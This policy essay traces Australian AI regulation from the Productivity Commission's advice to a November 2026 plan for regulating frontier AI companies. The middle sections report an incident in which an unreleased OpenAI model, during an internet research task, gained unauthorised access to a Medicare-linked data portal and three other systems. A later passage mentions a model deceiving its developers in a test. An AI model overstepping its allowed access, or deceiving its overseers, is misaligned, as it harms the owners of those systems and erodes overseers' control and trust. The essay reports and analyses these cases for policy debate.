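### Who is liable?

A law can be neutral in its wording and still be harder to use against a company that relies on AI. Someone who sues over a harm usually has to show who caused it and how. Sheard and colleagues, writing for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, worried about AI's opacity, which makes this harder to show, as do AI's complicated supply chains. A court can question an employee who wrongly refused a loan, but if a model made the decision, the lender may not know why, and it may blame the developer.

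The Productivity Commission agreed that AI could make it harder to prove what caused a harm or to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user should be responsible. But it considered the guardrails too rigid, because they would be unnecessary for high-risk uses where liability is already clear and insufficient for some where it is not.

This is a good reason not to rely on the guardrails alone, but a weaker reason to reject them, since the records they require could still help a court. A lawsuit cannot create those records after the harm has occurred.

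Davis and colleagues proposed a narrower solution, in which anyone responsible for a decision made using AI would be presumed liable for its impact unless they could rebut the presumption. The injured person would then have less need to explain how the model worked. The proposal is specific to AI, but Parliament could apply it to all automated decisions, including those made by simple systems like Robodebt's. Solving the liability problem may therefore require new law, but not necessarily law specific to AI.

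The presumption could also fall on the wrong company. The advocacy group Good Ancestors argued in its submission on the consumer law review that developers should bear the risks of their systems, because the Australian businesses that deploy them often lack the tools to manage those risks. Its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* summarises the submission, which also doubted that a technology-neutral approach would work in practice, given how generative AI behaves and how companies supply it. A presumption against the business that makes the decision would help the customer, but that business would still need a way to recover its losses from the developer.

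### Rules about process

In December the Productivity Commission also objected that the guardrails regulate processes and so do not directly prevent harm. It had seen a similar problem in privacy law, where businesses can treat consent and notification as a "tick box" exercise. An AI company could likewise complete all its paperwork and still sell a dangerous product.

Rules about outcomes depend on someone noticing the harm and tracing its cause. This is easier when a deepfake circulates online than when software rejects a job application. A penalty after a rare disaster may come too late. The medical device rules, the Commission's preferred example, also rely partly on process requirements and closely resemble the guardrails.

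Davis and colleagues disputed the assumption that mandatory guardrails had to be prescriptive. They wanted framework legislation that would require developers and deployers to take reasonable steps to reduce risk. The Commission recommended a similar approach to privacy, with a general duty to handle personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", backed by guidance and codes for particular sectors. A comparable duty for AI would be AI-specific, but it would let companies choose their own procedures.

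## Was it right to wait, and what did the government do?

Several of the Commission's critics agreed that the government should check existing law for gaps but did not want it to pause work on the guardrails in the meantime. The Human Technology Institute wanted the government to run a quick gap analysis alongside the guardrails. Unions and AI safety groups wanted a dedicated AI law, while business groups backed the pause.

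The Commission replied that guardrails designed before the reviews could not fit existing law. This is a good argument in areas such as medical devices, where the guardrails would add to detailed rules. It is weaker for the most advanced general-purpose models, because Australia had few laws aimed at the companies that train them, so a new rule was less likely to conflict with existing ones. The government could have paused the guardrails for hiring software and kept drafting the duties for developers of advanced models, but the Commission recommended pausing both.

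The Gradient Institute objected that the pause made sense only if AI changed slowly enough for ordinary reviews to keep up, or if the risks in the meantime were acceptable. It quoted the International AI Safety Report's statement that future advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". It also doubted that existing regulators and courts had the technical knowledge to judge what advanced systems can do.

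Unpredictable change is a problem for guardrails too. If Parliament defined high-risk models by the computation used to train them, the definition could soon be out of date. But the institute also wanted the government to have powers to intervene quickly where necessary, which a pause on every mandatory duty would not provide.

The pause also had no deadline, and the interim report did not make clear whether the pause would end once agencies completed their reviews or only after Parliament had implemented them. Australian governments can be slow to respond to reports on AI. A Senate committee finished an inquiry into AI in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about 16 months later, on 1 April 2026.

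### How the government dropped the guardrails

The government's economic roundtable opened on 19 August 2025, while the proposed pause was still a draft open for comment. The roundtable did not produce an AI law.

On 25 November the industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, due to start work in early 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. A union representative quoted in techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* welcomed the commitment to an institute that could hold developers accountable to Australian law. But testing a model only helps to enforce existing legal duties, and few of those applied to the developers of advanced models.

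The government published its National AI Plan in December. In the safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, it relied mainly on existing legislation and promised to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed". That allowed for new laws, but not for the economy-wide guardrails proposed in 2024.

The plan closely matched the Commission's advice, but there is no direct evidence that the interim report caused the decision. The government had also changed its industry minister. Ed Husic, who was minister when the Australian Government (2024) opened consultation on the guardrails, had planned an AI Act. His successor, Ayres, was more sceptical. ABC News (2026) reported in June 2026 that Ayres thought existing legislation gave enough protection when properly enforced, and was not persuaded that an Act developed that year would be adequate. Those remarks came six months after the plan, so they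 don't prove why the government made its decision in 2025, but they make the change of minister a plausible part of the explanation.

The Commission's final report, dated 10 December and released on 19 December, no longer recommended a pause, because the guardrails were by then what it called the government's "previous proposal". The report also softened the Commission's wording slightly, saying that any regulatory response to AI "should" be proportionate and risk-based, where in August it had said "must".

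The final report was firmer in another way. The Commission named the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of "whole-of-economy regulation" that should be a last resort. Unlike the pause, which would have ended at some point, this advice has no end date. It is also hard to see how an economy-wide law could ever meet the Commission's standard, because the same recommendation allows AI-specific regulation only for particular uses of AI.

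### A change of direction in 2026

In April 2026 the government still supported this approach. In its response to the Senate inquiry, it promised safety through "ongoing review and adaptation of laws", the new institute and international cooperation.

The change came on 15 July, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke at the University of Sydney. In the speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), he recalled that Australia had taken a different path from Thatcherism and Reaganomics in the 1980s. His media release of the same title promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie called the speech "a significant shift" in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

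Five days later, ministers from several departments published the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Henry Fraser, of the QUT School of Law, listed the priorities as a digital duty of care, consultation on further privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and a framework for automated decisions by government. Much of this list fits the Commission's approach, since the duty of care would cover digital services as well as AI, and privacy law applies to personal data however a business handles it.

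On 20 August Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from both government and opposition. The government did not yet know about the incident that would dominate the debate for the rest of the year.

### The Medicare incident

In September OpenAI told the government that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident described the system as a non-public model that had engaged in "mis-aligned activity" (behaviour its developer did not intend) during an internet research task.

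The direct harm seems to have been small. Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that the model had not obtained personal details. The delay in reporting was more serious. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, relayed the Guardian's report that OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not tell the government until mid-September. The model had also reached three other systems. Officials may have lost time too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts showed delays in Canberra.

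The department published the terms of reference on 24 September. They cover reporting duties, cooperation between AI companies and government, and whether current offences, penalties and enforcement are sufficient. This is close to the gap analysis the Commission wanted, but the work began after the incident.

The parliamentary committee was also looking into the incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to its members at a hearing in early October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He said the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in ways it should not. OpenAI would also support a mandatory reporting framework, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

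On 12 October the committee sent Albanese its early advice. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted the letter before the committee sent it.

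The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but some commit it only to considering or exploring a measure. For example, it agreed to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of incidents and misaligned behaviour. It also agreed to explore legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, which could make them more willing to come forward. Officials are to consider criminal law reforms, including penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

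Bot Mutiny, again citing the Guardian, reported that the government did not release the review's findings. The Commission had asked the government to complete its gap analyses and publish them. Without the findings, outsiders cannot check which laws the reviewers thought inadequate or whether they considered a technology-neutral alternative.

### The November plan

On the same day, Albanese announced a new regulator and safety standards, to be set in legislation, for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The standards would apply to all such companies that want to operate in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) added that the regulator would be able to impose significant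 penalties.

The companies would face six duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The government planned to introduce the bill in 2027. At a press conference after meeting state and territory leaders, Prime Minister Albanese said that national AI laws would pass "early next year" and would also deal with data centres' demand for water and energy.

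The Associated Press and White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* both described the plan as a response to the OpenAI incident. The incident probably influenced the reporting duty and the focus on frontier companies. But Albanese had promised AI standards two months before OpenAI's disclosure, so the government was already moving towards some kind of AI-specific rule.

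The plan is much narrower than the guardrails in the companies it covers, although it adds a duty to report incidents.

| | 2024 guardrails | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What brings a system within the rules | A high-risk use, or being a general-purpose model | Being a frontier model |
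| Risk management and security | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate before sale | Yes | Not among the six duties |
| Rapid incident reports to government | Not among the ten duties | Yes |
| Way for affected people to challenge outcomes | Yes | Not among the six duties |
| Enforcement | Undecided | New AI safety regulator |

An employer that buys software to rank job applicants would have had duties under the guardrails but probably has none under the November plan. A rejected applicant would still depend on discrimination law and any measures that follow from the July priorities. The plan therefore replaces only the part of the guardrails that dealt with advanced models. How many companies it covers will depend on how the bill defines "frontier", and the department never solved the same definition problem for general-purpose models in 2024.

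The committee's final report followed on 24 November. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported more than 40 recommendations, including support for the regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. The committee also wanted AI companies to pay Australian creators whose work they use for training, and to face penalties if they do not. The Commission had advised monitoring the copyright market for three years before considering any change.

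### Does the plan pass the Commission's test?

The Commission would allow AI-specific regulation only where existing frameworks cannot be sufficiently adapted and technology-neutral rules are infeasible or inadequate. Whether it was right to wait depends on the proposal.

Incident reporting is the easiest duty to write in neutral terms. Parliament could require any company whose software enters someone else's system without permission to tell the owner within a few days, whether or not the software uses AI. This rule would have covered the Medicare incident. But it would not cover a model that tried to deceive its developers in a test without entering anyone's system, and the review also wanted the government to consider reporting of misaligned behaviour. A neutral rule is therefore feasible but probably not adequate, which is enough to meet the Commission's condition as rewritten in December.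 The August wording would have ruled out an AI-specific rule because a neutral one was feasible.

The possible "failure to prevent" offence addresses a problem the Commission had foreseen, that AI can make liability harder to establish even when the law covers the harm. Computer-crime offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI said the incident was unintentional. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A technology-neutral offence for failing to control software would expose every software firm in the country to criminal liability. The problem so far concerns a handful of AI developers, so an AI-specific rule might well be less burdensome.

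The case for an AI-specific rule is strongest for independent evaluation. Few people would want to require outside tests for accounting software, but such tests matter for frontier models because even the developers cannot predict everything the models will do.

Read strictly, however, the Commission's position would rule out the whole plan, because it allows AI-specific regulation only for "use cases" and these duties apply to companies because of the models they build. The Medicare incident shows why that limit is a mistake. The model was not public, so an agency reviewing how Australians use AI would have had no reason to look at it.

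### Last resort or late safeguard?

Supporters of the Commission can argue that its approach worked as intended. The Commission advised relying on existing law and adding AI-specific rules only as a last resort, where a review found that nothing else would work. After the Medicare incident, officials reviewed the law, and the government proposed duties for a small group of companies instead of every business that uses high-risk AI. If the government had legislated in 2025, it might have imposed ten duties on thousands of businesses and still had no rule requiring OpenAI to report the incident.

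Critics can answer that the harm came before the safeguard, and that Australia was lucky the harm was small. This is true, but the guardrails probably would not have prevented the incident. Companies would have needed a certificate before putting a system on the market, and this model was not on the market. The duty to test for dangerous capabilities might have helped, if it applied to models still in development overseas. To have the guardrails in force by June 2026, the government would also have had to choose among its three legal options, pass a law and give companies time to comply.

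The more serious criticism is that a government can wait for risks to emerge only if it finds out when they do. In this case the government depended on OpenAI to tell it, and OpenAI did so about three months after the event. A reporting duty would have cost much less than the full set of guardrails and given the agencies reviewing existing law some evidence. The government could have introduced one in 2025 without settling anything else about the guardrails. Kwon's support for mandatory reporting suggests that OpenAI might not have resisted, although the company had just apologised to Parliament and was probably more agreeable than usual.
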